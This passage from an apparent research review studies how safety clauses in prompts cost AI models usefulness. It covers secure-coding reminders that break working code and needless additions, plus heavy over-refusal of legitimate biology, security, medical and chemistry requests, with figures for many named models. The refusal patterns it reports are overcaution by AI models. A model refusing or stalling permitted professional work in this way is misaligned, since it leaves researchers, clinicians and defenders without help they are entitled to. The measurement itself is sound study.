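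The case from Al Mamun and Uddin is a real loss. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B descriptions of weaknesses that might apply to a function for storing web headers. The function needed to block line breaks, which an attacker could use to insert extra headers. In four of five attempts, the model's code blocked them but also rejected any list of languages, even though the task gave such a list as an example of valid input.

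To find out how much the test values mattered, Farinha replaced them with values that follow published standards, such as longer passwords and valid card numbers, and reran the agents' existing programs. On FastAPI, the number of working and secure applications rose from 16 to 20 with the requirements and stayed at 17 without them. On Flask, it rose from 17 to 19 with the requirements and stayed at 19 without them. The requirements had appeared to lower this number slightly, but with the new values that difference disappeared on Flask and reversed on FastAPI. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the first results, and the three-application advantage on FastAPI could easily be due to chance.

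Scoring can also magnify a small loss, because a program usually counts as working only if it passes every functional test. Farinha tried the requirements on 59 short Python tasks from another benchmark, DualGauge, using Claude Opus 4.7. The number of programs that passed all their functional tests fell from 25 to 20 (8.5 percentage points), while the share of individual functional tests passed fell by only 1.3 points. The number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46.

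Of the 23 DualGauge programs that passed all their security tests only with the requirements, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha traced seven of these failures to security rules that the test wasn't designed for and four to details missing from the task description. Another four came from problems with running the code, and two from errors in the code itself. One person made these judgments, so the counts are approximate. They suggest that many of the programs failed because the code and the tests were based on different ideas of what the program should do, not because the model got worse at programming.

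The Last Secure Code Benchmark reduces this problem by requiring the known secure fix to pass its tests. Reviewers also checked that the descriptions fit both the vulnerable code and the fixed code. A secure program is therefore less likely to fail a functional test for being secure, which may be another reason why the reminder had so little effect on whether the code worked there. SusVibes also requires the secure fix to pass its functional tests, but a program stricter than that fix could still fail in either benchmark.

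A failed test can matter to a developer even if the program is arguably better. If existing apps send an extra field at login, a server that rejects extra fields will lock their users out. A prompt optimizer can't distinguish this failure from one caused by a useful password rule, because it receives only the test result.

### Additions that functional tests miss

A program can pass all its functional tests and still contain things nobody asked for. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compared 400 complete web applications that two coding tools built from identical task descriptions, with or without a block of security instructions. With the block, the applications declared roughly twice as many outside packages, and the tools often added logins and user sessions to applications that had no users.

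Developers have to keep each outside package up to date, and some packages have known flaws. Warnings about serious package flaws increased with the security block because the code used more packages, not because the code itself was worse. A developer would still have to deal with those warnings.

Farinha found similar additions in the applications that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. With the requirements, 16 of 28 programs limited request rates or resource use, and 21 turned off the automatic documentation of the application's interface. None did either without a reminder. Limits on requests may well be useful, but turning off the documentation could annoy a developer who relies on it.

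### Better models, or different tasks and wording?

Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, lost 7 points on SusVibes, while three newer models lost almost nothing on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. This is weak evidence that the newer models are better, because the two experiments used different tasks and very different guidance.

Other recent results don't fit that story. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, on 48 tasks in a coding agent. A security-focused prompt lowered its functional pass rate from 94.2% to 88.8%, while its correct-and-secure rate rose from 86.7% to 87.9%. The 5.4-point loss equals fewer than three tasks, so a few difficult ones could account for it, but it is as large as Claude Opus 4.5's loss on BaxBench when the prompt named the vulnerabilities.

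The amount of guidance explains the results somewhat better than the model's age. Single-sentence reminders changed the functional pass rate by between −3.2 and +2.5 points. The longer or more specific guidance on BaxBench and SusVibes mostly lowered it, by up to 21 points. BaxBench gives the best comparison, because Claude Opus 4.5 did the same tasks under both reminders and lost more than three times as much with the specific one.

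Still, specific guidance doesn't have to break programs. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents different kinds of guidance and measured how often they wrote code that worked but was vulnerable. A one-line reminder taken from SusVibes reduced that rate only from 27.5% to 25.3%. A security principle rewritten for the relevant class of code reduced it to 16.7%, with little observed loss of working programs.

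Guo and colleagues then had a program revise a library of such principles, keeping a revision only if it improved security and left the functional pass rate nearly unchanged. With the finished libraries, all three agents wrote working code at least as often as without them, and the share of their code that was both correct and secure rose by 8.9 to 11.6 points. The functional loss is therefore avoidable, at least when someone can test each wording for both security and function.

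The relevance of the guidance probably matters more than its length. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict which weaknesses a task might invite, then added short descriptions of them to the prompt. On one benchmark, models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with these descriptions and 44.2% with descriptions of random weaknesses. On another, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 49.7% to 69.6%. This helps explain the poor result on SusVibes, where most of the weaknesses the agent chose were irrelevant to the task.

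Other instructions in the prompt may change the effect too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents tend to match the security of the surrounding code, and do so more when told to follow existing conventions. In a project full of old, vulnerable code, such an instruction may work against a security reminder.

To find out whether security reminders break less code now that models are better, researchers would need to run older and newer models on the same tasks with the same reminders and a placebo clause, using functional tests that accept any reasonable security rule. The Last Secure Code Benchmark's reminder mentions the functional requirements as well as security, and mentioning them could have prevented failures that a plain security reminder would cause.

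## What do safety instructions cost professionals in security, medicine, chemistry and biology?

People who prevent harm use much of the same vocabulary as people who cause it. To remove malware, a security analyst has to ask how it survives a restart, and a biologist developing an antivenom has to describe the toxin. A model can mistake these questions for requests for help with an attack or a weapon. Many everyday requests in these fields are therefore borderline, and safety clauses cause the most refusals on borderline requests.

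Most studies of these fields used prompts with no safety clause, so they measure refusals learned in training or the effect of provider filters. They show how much legitimate work refusals can affect, but not how many more refusals a safety clause would cause. Two experiments, one in biology and one on disclosures of suicidal thoughts, changed the instructions while keeping the requests the same.

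### A biology assistant told to refuse when in doubt

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help designing and studying proteins on a computer, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group are for the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from a microbe under the strictest controls. If a model refuses only some of the requests in a group, the target is the likely reason.

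In the main test, the system prompt only told the model to be a helpful research assistant and to answer as completely as possible. For 36 of the requests, the researchers also tried other system prompts on five models, running each request five times. One of these prompts told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop or acquire harmful biological agents, and ended with "When in doubt, refuse." Another said the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

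| Model | No system prompt | User has credentials | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 87.2 | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These figures combine all three kinds of target, including toxins, which a developer might want the model to refuse to work on. But the restrictive prompt also made Nova Pro refuse most of the harmless work. The model refused 156 of 180 attempts, and only 120 of the 180 involved dangerous targets, so it refused at least 36 of the 60 that involved ordinary human proteins. Without a system prompt, it refused none. Mistral's 64 refusals could all have been for dangerous targets, so we can't tell whether the prompt made it refuse harmless work too.

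The restrictive prompt had little effect on the two Claude models because they already refused so many requests. With no system prompt, both refused every request about a dangerous target, and most of their refusals came from Anthropic's provider filter. For human proteins, Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time with or without the restrictive prompt. Opus 4.7's refusal rate rose from 83.3% to 100%, a difference of ten answers that could come from just two of the 12 requests. Deleting the restrictive instruction would therefore probably restore none of Sonnet's answers, although it would restore most of Nova Pro's.

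DeepSeek R1's result is the least reliable, because it depends on how the researchers handled a faulty judge. Three language models labeled the answers, and one marked 58.1% as "non-responsive", including long technical replies. Weidener and colleagues therefore stopped counting that label as a refusal. If they had counted it, R1's refusal rate would have been 93.3% with no system prompt and 77.2% with the restrictive one. The restrictive prompt would then have seemed to make the model more helpful.

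### Clinician-written guidance for suicidal disclosures

Some safety clauses reduce refusals. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The posts mostly express distress rather than ask for dangerous information, so a model that refuses may leave someone without support.

The plain prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The researchers added a label describing the signs of risk in the post, a protocol developed with clinicians, or both. Under the protocol, the model must silently judge the level of concern and follow the steps for that level. At the highest level, it must express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, point to emergency services and a crisis line, encourage contact with someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It must not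 give general advice.

Goel and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined, only referred the person elsewhere, or answered so generically that it did not engage with the post. They also checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as overlooking distress or giving inaccurate information. The table shows the results on Reddit posts, in percent, for the three models that refused most often.

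| Model | Added to the prompt | Refused | Replies with at least one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Nothing | 21.5 | 49.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Risk label | 18.6 | 59.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Clinicians' protocol | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 12.9 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk label | 1.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clinicians' protocol | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Nothing | 3.3 | 39.4 |
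| GPT-4o mini | Risk label | 1.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Clinicians' protocol | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The protocol on its own significantly reduced the share of replies with problems in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and collections of posts. The label identifies the kind of post a model is reading without instructing the model what to do. It made these three models more willing to engage with the Reddit posts, but their replies got worse.

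The researchers found something similar when they prevented refusals directly, by removing the refusal direction (the pattern of activations associated with refusing) from Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit refusals almost disappeared, but the share of replies with problems rose in five of six comparisons. On the Reddit posts, in a sample chosen to include many refusals, it rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini. The protocol's benefit therefore comes largely from its advice on how to reply.

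By these measures, the protocol improves utility, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. A language model, GPT-5-nano, scored both outcomes. The guided prompt also changed the model's role from a "helpful and empathetic" assistant to a "supportive, safety-focused" one, and there was no placebo clause. At the highest level of concern, the protocol limits replies to about 150 words. Shorter replies with no general advice give the model fewer chances to make an error, so the share with problems could fall without the replies becoming more useful. The scores also don't measure whether a person in distress would feel supported or seek help.

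### Stating credentials or authorization

A professional whose request might look suspicious can state their credentials, or a developer can do so in the system prompt. In the experiment by Weidener and colleagues, the Claude models refused requests about ordinary human proteins more often when the system prompt vouched for the user's credentials. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and Opus 4.7's from 83.3% to 100%.

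The evidence that credentials made things worse is weak. The researchers say the confidence intervals for Sonnet's two rates do not overlap, but the intervals they give, 30% to 54% and 49% to 73%, do. The intervals are also too narrow because they were calculated as if 60 answers to 12 requests were independent.

DeepSeek R1 refused less often when the system prompt mentioned credentials, but the same prompt also asked for complete answers. Under the main test's prompt, which asked for complete answers without mentioning credentials, R1 refused none of these requests. The instruction to answer completely could therefore explain the whole drop in refusals.

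*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that requests claiming authorization were refused more often in security work too. The study used 2,390 requests, all from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. Some requests mentioned authorization by saying, for example, that the user was on the "blue team" of defenders.

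Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a request sounded suspicious, which would produce this gap even if the claim had no effect. To check, the researchers had a language model rewrite the requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but it has two weaknesses:

- The rewriting changed more than the claim. In the published example, a "competition try-out" became a "challenge", and the purpose changed from training a team to improving the writer's own skills.
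- Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the refused requests. If they reran only those, some would probably have received an answer the second time even with no change in wording.

The samples are also small. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 130 requests mentioned authorization, so the drop after rewriting is about ten requests. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack-related word and an authorization claim, appears to come from about ten requests.

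Still, such claims could plausibly backfire because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A model can't verify the claim and may learn in training to treat it as a warning sign. Campbell and colleagues warn that a system prompt authorizing an agent to analyze threats might also increase refusals, but they tested only claims in users' messages. A paired comparison with the authorization sentence in the system prompt could give a different result.

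### Refusals in security work

The three models refused 12.2% of the students' requests overall, but the rate varied by task. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer to resist attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, and none about analyzing logs.

Attack-related words were linked to refusal but explain only part of it. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 such words, including "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained one of these words or an authorization claim scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. Replacing a few alarming words may therefore not be enough to get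 an answer.

The refusal rates are uncertain because a program labeled replies by searching for set phrases. These included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which can appear in a helpful explanation of a suspicious file, so the rate for malware analysis may be inflated. The researchers had people check 200 replies, 100 of which the program had labeled refusals. A majority of the reviewers disagreed with the program on 35 of those 100 and found five refusals it had missed among the other 100. The definition of refusal was also broad, since it included generic guidance that avoided actionable details.

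### Refusals in biology and chemistry

In the main *RefusalBench* test, 19 models received all 141 requests with the neutral system prompt. On requests about ordinary human proteins, 13 models refused at most 6% of the time. The other six refused at least 32.3% of the time, and the highest rates were from Kimi K2.6 (91.5%), Claude Opus 4.7 (76.6%) and GPT-5.5 (57.9%).

Refusal rates varied with the type of work even when the target was harmless. Across the four Claude models in the test, refusrates for requests involving human proteins ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 83.6% for designing enzymes and 100% for making proteins more stable, although the last figure comes from only three requests. Biologists in different specialties could therefore see very different refusal rates from the same model.

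The paper defines refusal inconsistently. In the main tables, a refusal is a reply that declines the request or deflects it to a different task. The methods section instead counts replies that decline or contain no usable answer, and according to the supplement, the main definition includes all three kinds of reply. For GPT-5.4 Mini on the most dangerous targets, the refusal rate is 42.1% under the tables' definition and 31.0% under the methods section's. DeepSeek R1's rate on human proteins is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement, probably because the second figure includes unusable answers.

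*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research to test agents that analyze biological data files. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of a model and the agent software around it. The researchers say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that developers may reasonably set different limits, so the refusals were not necessarily mistakes. A high rate shows that a system is stricter than the scientific journals that published the work.

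Refusals were a poor indicator of danger. The researchers also wrote 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data, and nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. Routine tasks often mention pathogens or toxins, while a task with a hidden hazard can look harmless from its wording.

Wintermute and colleagues also separated blocks by provider filters from refusals by the models. They identified blocks by the provider's error message or code, and used a language model to check the remaining runs for refusals. The filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%.

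A safety clause can affect only the tasks that get past the filter. If a filter blocks 40% of tasks and a clause makes the model refuse an extra 10% of the rest, total refusals rise by 6 percentage points. A test that didn't record the filter's blocks separately would understate the clause's effect on the model.

A second part of the experiment suggests that drawing attention to biosecurity can make the model itself more cautious. Instead of doing each task, agents judged whether it should be accepted. In one setup, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks, while the filter still blocked 40%. Judging a task is different from doing it, so this is only indirect evidence about a clause that tells an agent to watch for biological risks.

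*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 fields, including chemistry, biology, medicine and pharmacology, but also law and economics. The researchers created 600 harmless questions by rewriting dangerous ones to ask about defense, detection or emergency response, keeping the alarming terms. The table shows the percentages of these questions and of the 2,400 dangerous ones that four models refused. A language model judged the replies.

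| Model | Harmless questions refused | Dangerous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 54.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8 | 61.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused harmless questions more often than dangerous ones. Haiku 4.5 refused more dangerous questions than Sonnet did and far fewer harmless ones, so refusing dangerous requests doesn't require frequent over-refusal. The figures combine all 12 fields, so they don't show how a chemist or biologist in particular would fare.

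### Refusals of medical questions

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested a more recent model with no system prompt. They counted a reply as a refusal if Anthropic's system returned its refusal code or the text contained a refusal phrase. The table gives results for four text tests, in percent. A RareBench answer counts as correct if the model's first-choice diagnosis was right.

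| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5 correct, all questions | Fable 5 correct, answered questions | Claude Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 95.0 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 52.7 |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 99.4 | 0.4 | Too few answers | 27.4 |

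Opus 4.8, an earlier model, refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these tests. On MedQA, Fable 5 scored about 15 points lower than Opus 4.8 if refusals count as wrong answers, but slightly higher on the questions it answered. The refused questions weren't unusually hard. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three comparison models answered 215 correctly.

The refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions. On RareBench, the model had to suggest ten diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms. It refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, many of which involved inherited metabolic disorders in children.

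The standard RareBench request began with a statement that the model was a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases with a neutral request that omitted this statement, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%). Chance explains few of the 104 new answers, because the model had refused 99.4% of all cases the first time, and repeating the same request should have produced about seven answers at most. The rewording therefore reduced refusals slightly, but removing the role statement may not account for the whole reduction, because the neutral request also omitted the mention of rare diseases.

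The rewording helped with some diseases much more than others. The refusal rate was 99.7% in the largest group of cases, where inherited metabolic disorders were common, and 48.8% in a small group where most of the answered cases were autoimmune diseases in adults. The researchers present these as rates under the original request, but the rates for the four groups imply a total of 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, which matches the rerun.

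Okonkwo and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the refusals. Anthropic says that a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry protects Fable 5. If that filter caused the refusals, it blocked material far outside its stated purpose, such as routine exam questions, and did so far more often than Anthropic's estimated average across sessions. If it didn't, Fable 5 has some other safeguard that Anthropic hasn't publicly described. From outside the system, the researchers could not determine which explanation is right.

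The refusals appear to come from a block outside the model's ordinary text. Every RareBench refusal came with the refusal code and no text. In 39 of the 305 refused responses on MedXpertQA Text, the model had written substantial clinical reasoning before the block.

Fable 5 refuses so much of RareBench that the test can't show what a safety clause would cost it.

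## Which models are most affected by safety instructions?

The same safety clause can make one model nearly useless while barely changing another's behavior. In *RefusalBench*, for example, an instruction to refuse when in doubt affected Amazon Nova Pro far more than Mistral Large 3. Four differences could explain such gaps: the models' size, their skill at following instructions, their earlier safety training, and whether they reason before answering.

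Larger models may lose less performance than smaller ones from the same family, because they can better judge whether a safety instruction applies to the task. Skill at following instructions could increase or reduce this loss, because a model that follows instructions more closely reacts more strongly to a vague instruction but also stays within the limits of a precise one.

Earlier safety training determines how often a model refuses before anyone adds a clause. Suppose a clause multiplies the odds of refusal by k. A model that refused a share r of harmless requests will then refuse

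kr / (1 − r + kr)

If a safety instruction multiplies a model's odds of refusing by k, the refusal rate rises most for a model whose rate without the instruction is r = 1/(1 + √k). When k is 4, that is a model that already refuses a third of the requests, and the instruction raises its rate to two thirds. The same instruction raises a rate of 1% to about 4%, and a rate of 95% to about 99%. Models that almost never refuse and models that almost always do should change least.

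Reasoning could also reduce or increase the effect of safety instructions. A model that writes out its steps may infer that a rule about weapons doesn't apply to a math problem, or it may infer a danger that isn't there.

### One reminder on 17 models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports the widest test of a single safety prompt. The researchers simulated a robot that helps patients in a hospital room. The model received a description of the room and 11 robot skills, then answered each instruction with an action plan or a refusal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini generated 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless instruction of similar length.

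Of 72 models, 17 broke medical ethics in responding to more than 80% of the harmful instructions, either by carrying them out or in some other way. Nakao and Takemoto added Self-Reminder to these 17 and measured over-refusal on the harmless instructions before and after. It rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. If the reminder had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 80% of the time.

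The change was modest for most of the models, but MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, went from refusing 19 of the 270 harmless instructions (7.0%) to refusing 260 (96.3%). It raises the average over all 17 models by about 5 points, so an average would be a poor description of the other 16. The experiment used only one wording, and a paraphrase might have affected MedGemma differently.

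The scoring counted only explicit refusals, so it excluded cases where a model carried out half the task or asked a nurse for needless confirmation. The reminder could therefore have reduced performance more than these figures show.

The results are also weak evidence about safety training, because Nakao and Takemoto tested the reminder only on the least safe models. It reduced those models' average violation rate by only 5.5 percentage points, from 90.1% to 84.6%. They suggest that a reminder relies on what a model has already learned about safety, so it has little effect on a weakly trained model. Better-trained models might respond more strongly to the reminder, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

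### Earlier refusals in the conversation

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) examines how earlier turns of a conversation change an agent's behavior. In one experiment, the researchers filled the conversation with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent an ordinary task. Like those in the in-context defense, these exchanges are examples and contain no instruction. They show how easily a model starts refusing after seeing refusals, which may differ from how it responds to a rule.

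In a separate experiment, the researchers added a real safety clause to the system prompt that told the agent to put user safety first and politely refuse requests that seem harmful. They measured its effect only on harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the results for agents that had already completed one ordinary task. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmless tasks refused, no earlier refusals | Harmless tasks refused, 20 earlier refusals | Harmful requests handled safely, without → with the clause |
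|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 14.8 | 38.8 → 80.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 12.8 | 46.2 → 80.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 5.9 | 45.6 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 62.2 → 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.0 | 6.8 | 60.2 → 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.7 | 20.8 | 67.7 → 77.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8 | 1.8 | 87.7 → 94.6 |

The two Llama models changed most in both experiments, although one is almost nine times as large as the other. Model family seems to matter more than size here. In LPS-Bench, a safety prompt also lowered task completion for both Llama agents but for neither Qwen agent.

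The odds formula fits only loosely. Gemma 4 E4B already refused 15.7% of the harmless tasks, so it should have had the largest increase in refusals, but its refusal rate rose by only 5 percentage points. The examples multiplied its odds of refusal by about 1.4, so the factor k differs between models.

A model's sensitivity to safety instructions also depends on how far into a conversation it is tested. At the start, the safety clause raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses by 9 points, from 5.7% to 14.8%. After one ordinary task, the clause raised it by 42 points. This model would rank among the least responsive of the seven in a benchmark that starts a new conversation for every task, but first if it were tested one task later.

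The earlier refusals also reduced average success on two tests of tool use, by 4.3 and 2.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 20 points on the second test, and Qwen3.5 9B lost 13 on the first. But the refusals may not be the cause. As a control, Sun and colleagues used ordinary requests followed by short agreeable replies such as "Sure, I can help", and average success fell even more, by about 6 and 13 points. The models probably copied the pattern of replying in words without calling a tool.

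### An instruction to abstain

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested a written instruction on weaker and stronger models. Agents answered 557 factual questions by searching 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the full index and once after the researchers had removed every passage that contained the answer. In the second case, a correct answer could come only from the model's memory.

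The standard prompt already allowed the reply "unknown". The researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it "must answer unknown rather than guess" if the search results did not support an answer. The table shows the effect on questions with no answer in the index, as net changes across the paper's two sets of questions combined.

| Model | Answered "unknown", without → with the instruction | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
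|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.6% → 18.5% | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.1% → 42.9% | 3 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% → 37.0% | 22 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.6% → 14.2% | 18 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.3% → 20.6% | 87 | 23 |

Opus 5.5, the most accurate model on the full index, changed the most. With the instruction, it gave 87 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones, so the instruction is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 3.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen3 32B, that threshold is less than 0.1. A stronger model has more correct answers in memory, so it loses more right answers when it is told to ignore its memory.

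Whether those 87 answers are a real loss depends on the product. The model should withhold them in a legal research tool that must cite a source for every statement, but not in a quiz app.

When the index did contain the answer, the instruction did not clearly reduce accuracy, which rose in eight of ten comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 2 points in one. But Opus 5.5 searched more on the unanswerable questions, averaging 4.0 and 5.2 searches on the two question sets with the instruction, compared with 2.3 and 3.3 without it. The number of searches by the Qwen models hardly changed.

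The ranking of models reverses when the warning comes from the search tool instead of the system prompt. In another condition, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results. Chandradevan and colleagues report that this raised the abstention rate of the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5 from 24% to 84% on average, far more than the system prompt did. The rate for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, and they mostly answered from memory.

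These results fit the idea that better instruction followers react more strongly to a system prompt, but they don't establish it. The 5.5 models are newer as well as more capable, and come from a different company than the Qwen models. They also almost never abstained at first, so their abstention rate had more room to rise.

### What model makers advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers that newer models follow instructions more closely. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, and emphatic wording that once made a model use a tool often enough may now make it use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in a "literal and thorough manner" and advises developers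 to start over with the smallest prompt that works instead of carrying over every old instruction.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a later model, recommends a brief instruction over a list of cases. It warns that skills (reusable sets of instructions) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can worsen the output. It also says the model can occasionally stop to ask permission when it already has enough to proceed, and offers a sentence for automated systems that tells the model nobody is there to answer.

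This advice is mostly about tools, length and style, and neither company gives figures for how much emphasis reduces performance. If emphatic safety clauses work the same way, a clause written in capitals for an older model could plausibly cause more needless refusals in a newer one, but the guides include no tests of this.

The closest thing to a measurement is in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules were meant to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. The company also reports no gain in scores, so there is no sign that the deleted text had been lowering them. The result doesn't separate the effect of the safety rules from that of the other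 deleted text, and coding scores don't measure whether the agent became more dangerous.

Anthropic adapts one safety clause to the model. It publishes several versions of its guidance for applications that may receive questions about children's medicines, and tells developers to use the version for their model exactly as written. One version adds that adults asking about their own medicine should get the standard dose. This is probably because the model would otherwise apply the children's rule to adults, though Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

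### Trained-in refusals and reasoning

Smaller models may be more prone to refuse even before a safety instruction is added. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, gave eight models 60 harmless agent tasks with no safety clause. GPT-5 refused 8.3% of them and GPT-5 mini 10%, a difference of one task. The gaps were wider in the other families. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15%, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct refused none and Qwen3 32B refused 19%.

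If a clause doubled the odds of refusal for both Gemini models, Pro would refuse about 3% of the tasks, an increase of less than 2 points, and Flash, the smaller model, would refuse about 26%, an increase of 11 points. But Ma and colleagues found that agents sometimes appear to refuse a task because it is too hard for them, which could inflate the refusal rates of small models.

The pattern also has exceptions. Without a reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of Nakao and Takemoto's harmless robot instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably the smaller model, refused 25.9%.

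There is even less evidence on whether reasoning changes the effect of safety instructions. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The version that reasons before answering refused 27% of harmful tasks and the version that answers directly refused 74%, but on harmless tasks they differed by a single refusal. The two versions also had different training, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Among the reasoning models in the STAR-S experiment, a safety prompt tripled Qwen3's refusals on XSTest and barely changed DeepSeek's. In secure coding, Claude Opus 4.5 still had a drop in working programs when it used reasoning. A direct test would switch reasoning on and off in one model, with and without the safety instruction.

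### Does size predict the cost within a family?

Each of six comparisons tests a smaller and a larger model from the same family with the same added text. The table shows how much that text increased refusals or reduced successes on harmless tasks, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean performance improved.

| Added text and measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 earlier refusals, refusals added | Llama 3.1 8B: 14.8 | Llama 3.3 70B: 12.2 |
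| 20 earlier refusals, refusals added | Qwen3 4B: 5.9 | Qwen3 30B: 0.8 |
| 20 earlier refusals, refusals added | Gemma 4 E4B: 5.1 | Gemma 4 26B: 1.0 |
| LPS-Bench safety prompt, tasks lost | Llama 3.1 8B: 8.9 | Llama 3.1 70B: 5.4 |
| LPS-Bench safety prompt, tasks lost | Qwen3 8B: 0.0 | Qwen3 32B: −3.6 |
| Abstention instruction, answerable questions lost | Qwen3 8B: −1.1 | Qwen3 32B: 0.9 |

The larger model did better in five of the six comparisons. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, because they cover only three model families and reuse some models. Three of the comparisons measure the effect of examples, without any safety instruction.

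The meaning of "larger" is unclear in two of the pairs. Qwen3 30B and Gemma 4 26B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 3 billion and 4 billion, respectively). By that measure they are no bigger than the small models they were compared with, although they showed the clearest advantage. The Llama models use all their parameters for every token, and the difference between them was only 2.6 points for earlier refusals and two tasks out of 56 on LPS-Bench.

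Nakao and Takemoto studied 45 open-weight models, enough for a proper analysis, and found that larger size and later release each predicted fewer violations on harmful requests. They did not report the same analysis for over-refusal, and they gave the reminder only to 17 models from the unsafe end of the range.

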